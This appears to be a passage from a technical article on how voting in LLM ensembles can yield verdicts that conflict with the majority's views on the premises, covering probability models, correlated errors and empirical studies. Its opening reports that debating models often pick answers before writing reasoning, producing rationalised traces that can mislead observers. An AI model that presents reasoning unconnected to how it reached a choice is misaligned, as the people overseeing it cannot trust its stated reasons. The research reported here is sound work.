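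Batra and colleagues also investigated when members change their answers. In cases where a member would go on to change its answer, they made it answer right after reading the other responses, before it wrote any reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B already gave the new answer in 65.4% of these cases, compared with 22.3% in a control condition where members changed their answers after reconsidering without seeing the other responses. Two other models showed the same pattern, at 52.4% against 35.4% and 48.5% against 12.6%. In many cases, then, the reasoning a member writes after reading the other responses elaborates a choice it has already made.

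This is why the third possible ending for the three judges matters. Member 1 may settle on "not liable" while reading the other responses, then write that there was no breach because its new answer needs a reason. Its trace would be consistent and the split would be gone, but only because the majority's verdict had overturned the majority's premises. Members 2 and 3 might never have considered whether they were wrong about the premises they rejected. An observer who read only the final round might still conclude that the debate had brought the members to a shared view of the case.

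Premises can also drop out of the discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that discussions of ethical questions and news stories lost up to 72% of the facts needed to understand an issue, while the members' positions converged. If the final traces no longer mention the contract, an observer cannot tell whether a majority still believes it was valid.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports a related gap between the quality of a discussion and its effect on shared reasoning, based on 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The groups matched human scores for the quality of the process but made only small gains on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how closely people's agreement on the relevant considerations matches their agreement on what to do. The gains were mainly on tractable questions, not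 ethically contested ones.

To tell the endings apart, an experimenter would need to ask every member the same questions about the premises before and after the debate. If premises drive the changes, members should revise their judgments on the contract or the breach first, then change their verdicts to match. If verdicts drive them, the dissenting member should change its verdict and either keep its premise judgments or revise whichever one conflicts with the new verdict. A control group that reconsiders without reading anyone else's response would show how many of these changes happen without debate. The experimenter should also compare the final verdict with the premise majorities from the first round, since by the last round members may have adjusted their premise judgments to fit the verdict.

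## How often splits should be expected, and which vote is then right

A split requires a particular mix of opinions, and a simple probability model can be used to estimate how often it should occur. List assumes that each member independently holds one of four consistent sets of judgments, with the same probabilities for every member. A member accepts both premises with probability *a*, only P with probability *b*, only Q with probability *c* and neither with probability *d*. Under the contract rule, a member answers "liable" only if it accepts both premises, so it gives that answer with probability *a*.

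For *n* members, the probability that exactly *i* accept both premises, *j* accept only P, *k* accept only Q and *l* accept neither is

(*n*! / (*i*! *j*! *k*! *l*!)) × *a*ⁱ *b*ʲ *c*ᵏ *d*ˡ.

List calculates the probability of a split by adding these terms for every division in which both premises win a majority but their conjunction does not. With three members, only the three-judge profile qualifies. The members can fill its three roles in six ways, so the probability is 6*abc*, the same as for self-consistency.

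Since *a*, *b* and *c* cannot add up to more than 1, their product is largest when each is one third, which makes the probability of a split 6/27, or 2/9. An ensemble of three consistent, independent members therefore splits at most about 22% of the time, and it reaches that rate only if its members never reject both premises. If all four sets of judgments are equally likely, it splits 9.4% of the time.

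### Larger ensembles

Larger ensembles can split far more often. These are some of List's results:

| Probabilities of both, only P, only Q, neither | 3 members | 11 members | 31 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 11.3% | 32.1% | 49.8% | 71.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | 21.6% | 61.9% | 91.0% | 99.9% |
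| 0.49, 0.20, 0.20, 0.11 | 11.8% | 35.7% | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| 0.51, 0.20, 0.20, 0.09 | 12.2% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 42.0% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.20, 0.05 | 13.2% | 29.9% | 28.4% | 15.6% |

In the first row, each premise is as likely to win as to lose, so both win about a quarter of the time, but a majority of a large ensemble almost never accepts both. The rows for 0.49 and 0.51 start nearly the same and end at opposite extremes, because as the ensemble grows, the probability of a split approaches 1 if *a* is below one half and 0 if it is above. The ensemble has to be very large for this to happen, since with 1,001 members the probabilities are still only 74% and 26%.

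The limit can be misleading for ensembles of a practical size. In the last row, the split rate eventually falls toward zero as members are added, but it is more than twice as high with eleven members as with three.

Without any information about the members' probabilities, one could treat every division of the members among the four sets as equally likely. List (2005) also considers this assumption in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, calling it the "impartial anonymous culture". Three members can divide in 20 ways, only one of which is a split, so the probability of a split is 5%. It rises to 9.6% with eleven members and approaches 12.5% as the ensemble grows.

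### The accuracy threshold

List also derives the four probabilities from the members' accuracy. Suppose both premises are true, and each member judges each premise correctly with probability *p*, independently of its judgment on the other. Then *a* = *p*², *b* = *c* = *p*(1 − *p*) and *d* = (1 − *p*)², so three members split with probability 6*p*⁴(1 − *p*)².

For larger ensembles, let *M*(*x*) be the probability that a majority accepts something that each member accepts with probability *x*. Both premises win with probability *M*(*p*)². Sometimes a single majority accepts both premises, in which case the verdict vote also says "liable" and there is no split. This happens with probability *M*(*p*²), so the probability of a split is

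*M*(*p*)² − *M*(*p*²).

For eleven members with an accuracy of 0.6, *The doctrinal paradox* gives 56.8% for the first term and 16.6% for the second, so they split 40.2% of the time. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Accuracy on each premise | 3 members | 11 members | 31 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12.4% | 40.2% | 70.5% | 95.6% |
| 0.7 | 13.0% | 37.7% | 52.6% | 58.0% |
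| 0.8 | 9.8% | 14.3% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 3.9% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With three members, splits are most frequent at an accuracy of two thirds, where they occur 13.2% of the time. At this accuracy, both premises win a majority fairly often, but members still make enough mistakes for two of them to be wrong on different premises.

Suppose both premises are true. As members are added, a majority for each premise becomes increasingly certain if accuracy *p* is above one half. A majority for the verdict becomes increasingly certain only if *p*², the probability that a member accepts both premises, is above one half, which requires *p* to be above √0.5, or about 0.707. The probability of a split therefore approaches 1 if *p* is between 0.5 and 0.707, and 0 if *p* is above 0.707.

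List contrasts these splits with Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle. In large groups, cycles are very rare if voters are even slightly more likely to choose the best option than any other. But a similarly slight advantage in judging each premise makes a split almost certain in such groups when both premises are true.

### More premises and longer chains of reasoning

If the conclusion requires *k* premises, all of them true, a member accepts them all with probability *p*ᵏ. The threshold for *p* rises to 0.5^(1/*k*), which is about 0.79 for three premises, 0.87 for five, 0.93 for ten and 0.97 for twenty. An ensemble can therefore reject the conclusion even when its members are right about nearly every premise.

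Suppose three members check a valid proof with 20 steps, and each correctly accepts any given step 95% of the time. A member accepts the whole proof 36% of the time, so a majority vote on whether the proof is valid is right 29% of the time. In a vote on the individual steps, a majority accepts all 20 of them 86% of the time. The ensemble therefore splits in 57% of cases. Members mostly make mistakes on different steps, so in the step vote the other two usually outvote the one who is wrong. In the whole-proof vote, a member who wrongly rejects any step votes against the proof.

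This suggests that conclusion-based voting is a poor way to check long arguments, but the calculation applies less well to long traces in general. An early mistake in a trace can change every step that follows, so the steps are not independent judgments. The number of possible answers matters too. If only 36% of samples solve a mathematics problem, the right answer can still win if the wrong answers differ from one another, which was the original argument for self-consistency. With a yes-or-no question, all the mistaken members vote the same way, so the right answer would lose.

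Voting on each step can make very long tasks feasible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER, which samples answers to one small step until one answer is *k* votes ahead. If each sample is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If each sample is correct 90% of the time and an answer needs a lead of eight votes to win, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in 43 million steps. A run of a million steps would then succeed about 98% of the time, whereas a run with only one sample per step would have practically no chance of succeeding.

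### When a premise is false

All these figures assume that every premise is true. Suppose instead that the contract was valid but the defendant did not breach it. A split still requires a majority to accept the breach, which is now a mistake. For three members, the probability of a split becomes 6*p*³(1 − *p*)³.

| Accuracy | 3 members, both premises true | 3 members, one false | 11 members, both premises true | 11 members, one false |
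|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12.4% | 8.3% | 40.2% | 15.7% |
| 0.7 | 13.0% | 5.6% | 37.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.8 | 9.8% | 2.5% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

When one premise is false, adding members makes a majority more likely to reject it, so the probability of a split approaches zero if members' accuracy is above one half. Splits are even rarer when both premises are false, because a majority must then be wrong about each. With three members and an accuracy of 0.6, the probability of a split in that case is 5.5%.

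The expected split rate therefore depends on the questions as well as the members. If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, the average rate for three members with accuracy *p* is 1.5*p*²(1 − *p*)², or 8.6% at an accuracy of 0.6 and 1.2% at 0.9. A test set in which most correct answers are "liable" would produce more splits.

When either premise is enough for a "yes", the pattern reverses, and splits are most common if both premises are false. Suppose reviewers check a correct program with two suspicious lines and are right about each line 60% of the time. Each reviewer then has a 64% chance of reporting at least one bug. A large group voting on the whole program would almost certainly call it faulty, even though a majority would clear each line.

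### Members with different probabilities

List gives every member the same probabilities, while Liu and Xia let them differ. An imaginary adversary assigns each member a set of probabilities from a permitted range, to make splits either as likely or as unlikely as possible. The members' probabilities can be related in any way, but once they are set, the members' judgments must be independent of one another. Every combination of judgments must also have some minimum probability.

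Liu and Xia prove that, for any connecting rule and any number of premises, the probability of a split behaves in one of four ways as the number of members *n* grows:

- It is exactly zero.
- It falls exponentially.
- It falls in proportion to 1/√*n*.
- It stays above some positive constant.

The third case arises only when the verdict repeats or denies a single premise, so that a conflict can come from ties. For a rule with two necessary premises and more than one member, splits disappear either quickly or never.

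In one example, every member has either a 64% or a 70% chance of accepting both premises, and the probability of a split falls exponentially. In another, some members are equally likely to hold any of the four sets of judgments, while others have a 4% chance of accepting neither premise and a 32% chance of holding each of the other three sets. Splits then persist whichever probabilities the adversary assigns.

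Whether a large ensemble splits depends on the average of its members' probabilities, so a mixture of models can split even if neither model would on its own. Suppose one model accepts P 95% of the time and Q 40% of the time, while another does the reverse. A large ensemble built from either model alone would reject one of the premises, and the premise and conclusion votes would agree. In an equal mixture, the average acceptance rate is 67.5% for each premise, but only 38% of members accept both, so a large enough ensemble would nearly always split.

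The theorem does not give the size of the constant, which could be 1% or 90%. For an ensemble of five, it is more useful to add up the individual terms, as List does.

### Dependence between one member's judgments

List also assumes that a member's judgments on the two premises are independent. If members tend to get both right or both wrong, fewer of them accept exactly one premise, and splits become rarer. If both premises are true and each member has a 60% chance of accepting each one, independent judgments mean that a member accepts both 36% of the time, and three members split in 12.4% of cases. If each member instead accepts both 50% of the time, splits fall to 3%. If every member always accepts both or neither, splits are impossible, as List points out.

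Dependence in the other direction makes splits more common. If members with the same 60% acceptance rates accept both premises only 20% of the time, the probability of a split rises to 19.2%. Such dependence also moves the threshold above which splits vanish in large ensembles. A member who accepts each premise with probability *p* must accept both with probability at least 2*p* − 1, so splits are certain to vanish only when *p* is above 0.75.

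Language models could show either kind of dependence. A model that settles on a verdict and then finds reasons for it may bias its judgments of both premises toward that verdict, which would reduce splits. But a model that has found one decisive reason to answer "no" may concede the other premise for the sake of argument, which would increase the number of members that accept exactly one premise.

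The premises in the contract case can be extremely dependent on each other. *The doctrinal paradox* notes that a judge who finds no contract may also have to find no breach, since there was nothing to breach. Then no judge can accept only Q, and 6*abc* is zero. The three-judge example works only if Q means that the defendant did something the alleged contract would have prohibited. A test for splits in an ensemble therefore needs premises that can be true or false separately.

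### When members make the same mistakes

Dependence between members is a different matter. Researchers often measure it by the average correlation ρ between the members' errors, and convert this into an effective number of independent votes:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 inference questions. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. On one set, the models' majority was right 72% of the time, whereas Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

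The fact that some questions are harder for everyone explained only 7% of the shortfall when Kohli sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% with ten levels. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and a question that people find easy may still be hard for models.

More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, made ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

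Correlated errors can make splits rarer or more common. If all members make the same judgments, the ensemble is as consistent as any one of them and cannot split. If nine members instead form three independent groups of three, and everyone in a group always agrees, the ensemble splits as often as three independent members would. When both premises are true and accuracy is 0.6, this grouping lowers the probability of a split from 35% for nine independent members to 12%. When accuracy is 0.9, it raises the probability from 1.4% to 3.9%, because nine independent members would outvote more of the mistakes.

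Whether the votes split also depends on which members share which mistake. Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors that most judges share from errors concentrated in a smaller group, and find that the average correlation does not capture the difference. That difference also affects splits. If most members wrongly reject the contract, that premise loses and the vote on the verdict agrees with the premise majorities. If three of nine members wrongly reject the contract and three others wrongly reject the breach, each premise wins by six votes to three, but the verdict loses by six votes to three.

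Neither study collected judgments on separate premises. Estimating the split rate would require the correlations between members' judgments on each premise, not just between their final answers.

### Average accuracy hides the difficult questions

When the members are samples from one model, their errors can be correlated even though no sample affects another. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, explain this by the varying difficulty of the questions. If *p*ₖ is the model's accuracy on question *k* and *p̄* is its average accuracy, the correlation is

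ρ = Var(*p*ₖ) / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)).

ρ is 0 if every question is equally difficult, and 1 if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong. Samples for a given question are independent, so List's model applies to each question separately but not to the average across questions.

Suppose a model judges each premise correctly 90% of the time on average, with perfect accuracy on three quarters of the cases and 60% accuracy on the rest. Assume that both premises are true in every case.

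| | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split rate calculated from the 90% average | 3.9% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| Actual split rate across all cases | 3.1% | 10.0% | 23.9% |

All the splits come from the difficult quarter. Nearly one case in four produces a split even in a large ensemble, but a developer who put the average accuracy into the formula would conclude that large ensembles almost never split.

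In large ensembles, splits over two true premises are concentrated in cases where accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.707, rather than in the most difficult cases. If accuracy on a true premise is well below one half, most members reject it, and the verdict matches that majority even though both are wrong.

Fortuna and Bertalanič's results suggest that such cases may be fairly uncommon for some models. They tested 13 open-weight models on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, and found correlations from 0.53 to 0.97, averaging 0.78. Values this high mean that a model tends to get a given question either right or wrong nearly every time. However, the prompts asked the models to answer before explaining. Two models reasoned first anyway, and their correlation was lower, at 0.66 compared with 0.81 for the others. All these figures concern final answers, so a model could still reach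 the same verdict each time while varying on the premises.

### Which vote is right?

When liability requires two premises and each member votes consistently, a split between the premise vote and the verdict vote always means that the premise vote yields "liable" and the verdict vote yields "not liable". The premise vote is right if both premises are true, and otherwise the verdict vote is right.

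Suppose the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. In the three-judge case, judge 2 is wrong about the breach and judge 3 is wrong about the contract. Premise-based voting correctly finds the defendant liable, because the other two judges outvote each mistake. Conclusion-based voting gives the wrong verdict, because judges 2 and 3 both vote against liability.

Now suppose the contract was valid but the defendant did not breach it. The judges' opinions are the same, but "not liable" is now correct. Judge 2 reaches it for the right reasons, while judge 3 is wrong about both premises and reaches it by luck. Conclusion-based voting returns the correct verdict because it counts judge 3's vote, whereas premise-based voting counts judge 3's mistaken belief in a breach and returns "liable".

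Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, show that the better method depends on the goal. Premise-based voting is always better if the group must reach the correct conclusion for the right reasons, with no mistakes about the premises. If only the conclusion has to be correct, premise-based voting is still usually more reliable, but conclusion-based voting is sometimes better.

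The first result holds because conclusion-based voting succeeds for the right reasons only if one majority is right about both premises. Each premise then has a correct majority, so premise-based voting also succeeds. The reverse does not hold, because the two correct majorities may consist of different people. In the notation above, the probability of success is *M*(*p*²) for conclusion-based voting and *M*(*p*)² for premise-based voting.

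For eleven members with an accuracy of 0.7, the figures from *The doctrinal paradox* give:

| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, both premises true | 85.0% | 47.3% |
| Right verdict, one premise false | 92.8% | 98.5% |
| Right verdict for the right reasons, in either case | 85.0% | 47.3% |

When one premise is false, conclusion-based voting almost always returns the right verdict, but a majority holds the right reasons for it less than half the time.

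In *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of their paper, Bovens and Rabinowicz use the example of a university department deciding whether a candidate is good enough at both teaching and research to deserve tenure. They find that conclusion-based voting does best in small groups with low accuracy, at universities where few candidates meet the standards. In those conditions, many members reject an unsuitable candidate for mistaken reasons, and there are too few votes to correct mistakes about each premise.

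If each premise is true half the time, three members with an accuracy of 0.6 reach the right verdict in 73.4% of cases by voting on the conclusion and 71.0% by voting on the premises. At an accuracy of 0.8, voting on the premises is better, with 90.1% right compared with 89.1%. With 101 members and an accuracy of 0.6, voting on the premises is right in about 98% of cases and voting on the conclusion in about 75%.

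### Judging a particular split

The same assumptions show which vote to trust after a split has occurred. If a premise is initially as likely to be true as false and wins by a margin of *m* votes, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it is true as

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵐ).

In the three-judge case, each premise wins by a single vote, so each is true with probability *p*, the accuracy of a single judge, and both are true with probability *p*². If *p* is 0.6, this is 36%, so "not liable" is more likely to be correct. If *p* is 0.8, it is 64%, so "liable" is more likely to be correct. The two verdicts are equally likely to be correct when *p* is about 0.707.

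Larger margins on the premises strengthen the case for premise-based voting. In the tax example, each condition won by seven votes to four. If each member's accuracy is 0.6, each condition has a 77% probability of being true, and both together have a 60% probability. If each had won by eight votes to three, the probability that both are true would be 78%. These calculations treat every vote as independent evidence. If the members share mistakes, a large margin may be little stronger as evidence than a small one.

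One of the two possible mistakes may also be worse than the other. *The doctrinal paradox* compares the chance of wrongly finding liability when exactly one premise is false with the chance of wrongly denying it when both are true. If these errors count equally, premise-based voting is better for any odd number of members above one and any accuracy between 0.5 and 1. With eleven members, conclusion-based voting is better only if a wrong "liable" is at least 2.6 times as bad as a wrong "not liable" when accuracy is 0.6, or at least 64 times as bad when accuracy is 0.9. Such weights might be reasonable for an ensemble that decides whether to delete someone's files.

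The path-by-path rule, as *The doctrinal paradox* calls it, is a compromise between the two methods. The group says "liable" if the members who accept both premises outnumber those who reject P and also outnumber those who reject Q. For example, if five of eleven members accept both premises, three accept only P and three accept only Q, the rule returns "liable", because five accept both while only three reject P and three reject Q. In the tax example, it returns "no", because only three traces accept both conditions, while four reject the first and four reject the second. With three or five members, the rule always agrees with conclusion-based voting.

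The result of premise-based voting can also depend on how far back in the argument the vote takes place, a problem Bovens and Rabinowicz call instability. Suppose a contract is valid if there was either a written or an oral agreement. One member finds only a written agreement, another finds only an oral one and a third finds neither, but all three believe that the defendant broke the alleged terms. If the members vote on whether the contract was valid, they find that it was by two to one, so the defendant is liable. If they vote separately on the written and oral agreements, they reject each one by two to one, so the defendant is not liable. Two of the three members vote "liable" when asked for a verdict, so this ensemble has a split only when it votes on the two agreements separately.

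## What experiments show about how often verdicts and reasons conflict

In probability theory, the split rate can be anywhere from zero to almost 100%, depending on how accurate the members are and how their mistakes are related. There appears to be no published measurement of the rate in an LLM ensemble. In 2021, Liu and Xia wrote that it was unclear whether the doctrinal paradox was a significant concern in practice, and it remains unclear for language models. The evidence is indirect. Some studies have collected part of the data needed to count splits, and others have measured related problems.

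### Studies that come close to a direct count

Counting these conflicts directly requires premise votes and verdict votes from the same members on the same cases. The closest design comes from research on systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question. Reviewers check thousands of titles and abstracts against a list of criteria, and normally keep a paper only if it meets all the inclusion criteria and none of the exclusion criteria. The criteria are the premises, and the verdict is whether to keep the paper. An ensemble's verdict would conflict with its reasons if, for each criterion, a majority found that the paper passed, but a majority also voted to exclude it.

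*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tested eight recent models on a 5% sample of 34,528 screening decisions, examining both their overall decisions and their decisions on individual criteria. The models mostly agreed on the overall decisions, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but they disagreed more on some criteria than on others. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers worked out the overall decision from a model's decisions on the criteria.

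This does not establish that splits were rare, because the comparison concerns one model at a time, and two sets of decisions can be equally accurate while differing on many papers. Many such differences were possible here because the models' decisions had an average correlation of only 0.365 with the correct ones.

Huotala and colleagues note that most research on screening treats it as a single yes-or-no decision, with little analysis of the criteria. The ensembles in *SciLitBench* (2026), for example, vote on whether to include a paper. One of them kept a paper if at least three of five strong configurations voted for it, or at least four of ten more lenient ones. It caught every relevant paper, but only 27.5% of the papers it kept were relevant. A threshold below one half can prevent some conflicts between the verdict and the majority's view of the premises. If each of two premises has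 majority support but only five of eleven members accept both, a majority vote on the conclusion returns "no", while a 40% threshold returns "yes".

Panels of models that grade answers usually vote on the premises but not on the verdict. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems 120 professional questions about office documents. Experts had broken the reference answers into 5,414 claims, about 45 per question. For each claim, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 voted on whether the system's answer stated it. The score is the share of claims that pass, and no judge gives a verdict on the answer as a whole.

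Any two of these three judges reached the same result as the full panel on 78% to 89% of claims. If a tied pair counts as a mismatch, the three judges were divided on roughly a quarter of claims. That much disagreement could often make the majority's verdict on an answer conflict with the majority's findings on its claims. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it makes certain required claims, and a majority of the panel finds that it makes each one. If each claim independently has a one-in-four chance of dividing the judges, and each judge is equally likely to be the dissenter, at least two judges will reject the answer 4% of the time with two required claims and 63% of the time with ten.

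Those figures are probably too high for this panel, because Gemini was stricter than the other two judges and most disagreements involved it. If only Gemini rejects any claims, the other two judges accept the whole answer and there is no split.

### Weighing answers by their steps

The most detailed indirect evidence comes from Reasoning Consensus, a system by Parulekar and colleagues that breaks reasoning traces into steps and favors answers whose steps appear in many traces. They sampled three traces per question from each of four small open models, for a total of twelve. The 1,619 questions came from seven benchmarks covering US tax law, graduate-level science, clinical medicine, formal logic and three kinds of story puzzle, including murder mysteries. They ran every question three times, for a total of 4,857 cases.

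A larger model first turns each trace into a graph that links every step to the steps it relies on. The system then merges matching steps, considering only groups with an average similarity of at least 0.55 on a scale where 1 is identical. If a step relies on no other step, its weight is the share of traces that state it. The weight of any other step *c* is

*W*(*c*) = α(*c*) × maxₕ φ(*h*).

Here α(*c*) is the share of traces that state the step, *h* is a set of premises that some trace gives for it, and φ(*h*) is the average weight of those premises. The formula uses the set with the highest average. If eight of twelve traces state a step and the highest average is 0.5, the step's weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The system weights each final answer in the same way and returns the one with the highest weight.

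Its average accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote over the same traces. Mixture-of-agents scored 70.3%, and a debate method called ReConcile scored 69.5%. Reasoning Consensus also used about four times as much text as voting. It differed from voting mainly when the vote was close:

| Lead of the top answer, as a share of votes | Share of cases | Accuracy of voting | Accuracy of Reasoning Consensus |
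|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 5.3% | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| Under 25 points | 13.6% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| 25 to under 50 points | 16.9% | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| 50 points or more, but not unanimous | 40.2% | 74.3% | 74.2% |
| Unanimous | 24.0% | 87.4% | 87.4% |

The system changed a wrong answer to a right one in 110 cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 91, for a net gain of 19. These changes make up 4.1% of all cases. Tied votes alone produced a net gain of about 22, so the system did slightly worse than voting on the remaining cases.

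In one of these ties, the verdict on a statement about a person's tax was "correct" in six traces and "incorrect" in the other six. All or nearly all the traces started from the same facts. The best-supported argument for the wrong answer relied on a miscalculation of 28% of $33,217 that appeared in only two traces. The system chose the argument for the right answer, which had broader support.

On the law, science and medicine questions, where correct traces tend to cite the same rules and facts, the system was right and voting wrong 58 times, and the reverse happened 33 times. On the logic questions, the system was right and voting wrong 7 times, and the reverse happened 13 times. In nine of those 13 cases, the correct answer was "uncertain". There are many ways to justify that answer, so the traces' steps matched less often.

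The system follows agreement on steps whether or not the steps are true. When it corrected an error, agreement on steps was 8.4 percentage points higher among traces for the right answer than among traces for the leading wrong answer. When it introduced an error, agreement was 6.4 points higher among traces for the wrong answer.

### Why 4.1% is not a split rate

The 201 changed results do not correspond exactly to the cases in which the reasons supported one answer and the votes another, because some of those conflicts would leave the result unchanged and some of the changes had other causes.

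The three-judge case is an example of a split that Reasoning Consensus would not correct. Suppose each trace states its judgments on the contract and the breach, draws a conclusion, and gives an answer. "Valid contract" and "breach" each appear in two of the three traces, so each has a weight of 2/3. Only one trace concludes "liable", and the final weight of that answer is

1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.07.

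The grounds for "not liable" are weaker, since only one trace denies the contract and only one denies the breach. But two traces reach that conclusion, so its final weight is

2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.15.

"Not liable" wins by two to one, as it does in the ordinary vote. The formula counts an answer's supporters twice, once for the concluding step and once for the answer itself. If the system did not match the two "not liable" conclusions as the same claim, both answers would have a weight of 0.07, and a majority vote would break the tie in favor of "not liable".

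Parulekar and colleagues say their score amplifies the vote and preserves clear majorities. It can never change a unanimous answer, but a unanimous verdict can still conflict with the premise majorities when there are three premises or some members are inconsistent. The true number of splits could therefore be much higher than 201.

The true rate of conflict could also be much lower. The system has no connecting rule, so it can't check whether an answer follows from the most popular premises. It may choose a minority answer only because the traces supporting it are worded alike. Some of the changes were in tied votes, where there was no majority verdict to overturn. Errors in extracting the steps can also cause changes. In one run that used a smaller model for this, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.3%, below the 68.9% for voting.

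The tax-statute case about Alice and Bob, in which eight of twelve traces reached the wrong verdict, shows how hard it is to classify a single example. The provision covers "a son or daughter of a brother or sister of the taxpayer", and Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother. The eight traces were wrong because they treated Alice, not Bob, as the taxpayer.

Reasoning Consensus also gave the wrong answer, although four traces stated the minority's key step, that Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother, and only three stated the majority's, that Bob is her uncle. If the system recognizes all the matching conclusions, the votes count twice, so an eight-to-four lead multiplies an answer's weight relative to its rival by four, which a small advantage on one step cannot overcome.

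This looks like an ordinary wrong majority. All eight traces in the majority misidentified the taxpayer, so a vote on the taxpayer's identity would have gone the same way as the vote on the answer. One could call it a split by counting only stated steps, since more traces support the minority's step than the majority's.

### Correct minorities that lose the vote

Researchers can find a correct minority from the final answers alone, so they have measured correct minorities much more often than splits. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* measured them while testing AgentAuditor, its system for comparing traces at the points where they diverge. Three agents answered two sets of factual questions, MuSiQue and TriviaQA. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the vote was wrong 70% of the time, and in 83% of those errors no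 agent had the right answer. In the other 17%, or about 12% of all questions, at least one agent was right but the vote returned a different answer. The corresponding share on TriviaQA was about 10%.

After training, AgentAuditor recovered 65% of these lost answers on MuSiQue and 48% on TriviaQA. It also overturned some correct votes, so its accuracy gains over voting were smaller than the recoveries alone would have produced: 4.4 points on MuSiQue and 3.5 on TriviaQA.

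On grade-school mathematics, AgentAuditor recovered 65% of the right answers that had lost the vote. A model that solved the problem again recovered 35%, and a general-purpose judge that read the whole traces recovered 7%. The minority's traces evidently contained useful information that both the vote and the general-purpose judge missed.

Even so, the 10% and 12% figures do not estimate the split rate. They may overstate it because the system mainly targets majorities that make the same mistake for the same reason, and a vote on the premises would repeat that mistake. Many factual questions also lack fixed premises and a rule connecting them to the verdict. The figures may also understate the rate because they leave out every split with a correct verdict.

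One worked example in the study comes close to a split. Six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four slices of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has twelve slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so they need three of each, or six pizzas. One agent adds all the slices together before converting them into pizzas, which makes the conversion meaningless. Another counts the host, Kate, as a seventh eater, and the third makes neither mistake.

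| | Convert each kind separately? | Six people eating? | Six pizzas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

This example has the same form as the three-judge profile. Only one agent makes each mistake, but two agents get the wrong total. The entry for agent 1 on the number of eaters is inferred, because the only error the study reports for that agent is in combining the slices. If the entry is right, a vote on the two steps would have given the correct answer. One example can't show how often such profiles occur, but it suggests that they occur in ordinary word problems as well as in legal cases.

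### The same answer for different reasons

Wawer and Chudziak had five agents decide whether to keep or remove each of 600 online posts. The agents agreed on 142 posts, but their reasoning was dissimilar in 118 of those cases (83%) by the study's measure.

The agents' reasoning was also dissimilar in 83% of the posts on which they disagreed (382 of 458). Knowing that they agreed on a decision therefore gives essentially no information about whether their traces met the similarity threshold. The researchers had told each agent to take a different perspective, such as preventing harm, protecting free expression or applying the law. Agents with those instructions would tend to write different things even without a real dispute. The sample also covered posts with different levels of disagreement among human annotators, so it does not represent ordinary moderation work.

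Parulekar and colleagues found a similar variety of reasoning without assigning perspectives. On average, correct traces shared 28.5% of their steps if they came from different models and 36.9% if they came from the same model. For each question, the researchers also compared the best-supported explanation of the chosen answer with a random alternative explanation of the same answer. The two typically shared 29% of their steps.

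Low overlap between reasons often reflects compatible arguments. In one puzzle, the answer in all twelve traces was that a character called Clara would look for a vase in the display window. Some traces contained direct arguments for that location, and others contained arguments against the alternatives. A member that gave one kind of argument could easily accept the other, so the members did not disagree on the premises.

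Unanimous medical answers are a harder test of whether agreement rests on shared reasons. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled a small Qwen model eight times per question. The system stopped if all eight samples agreed in the first round, and otherwise searched medical texts and asked again.

| Benchmark | Unanimous in the first round | Share of those answers that were wrong |
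|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

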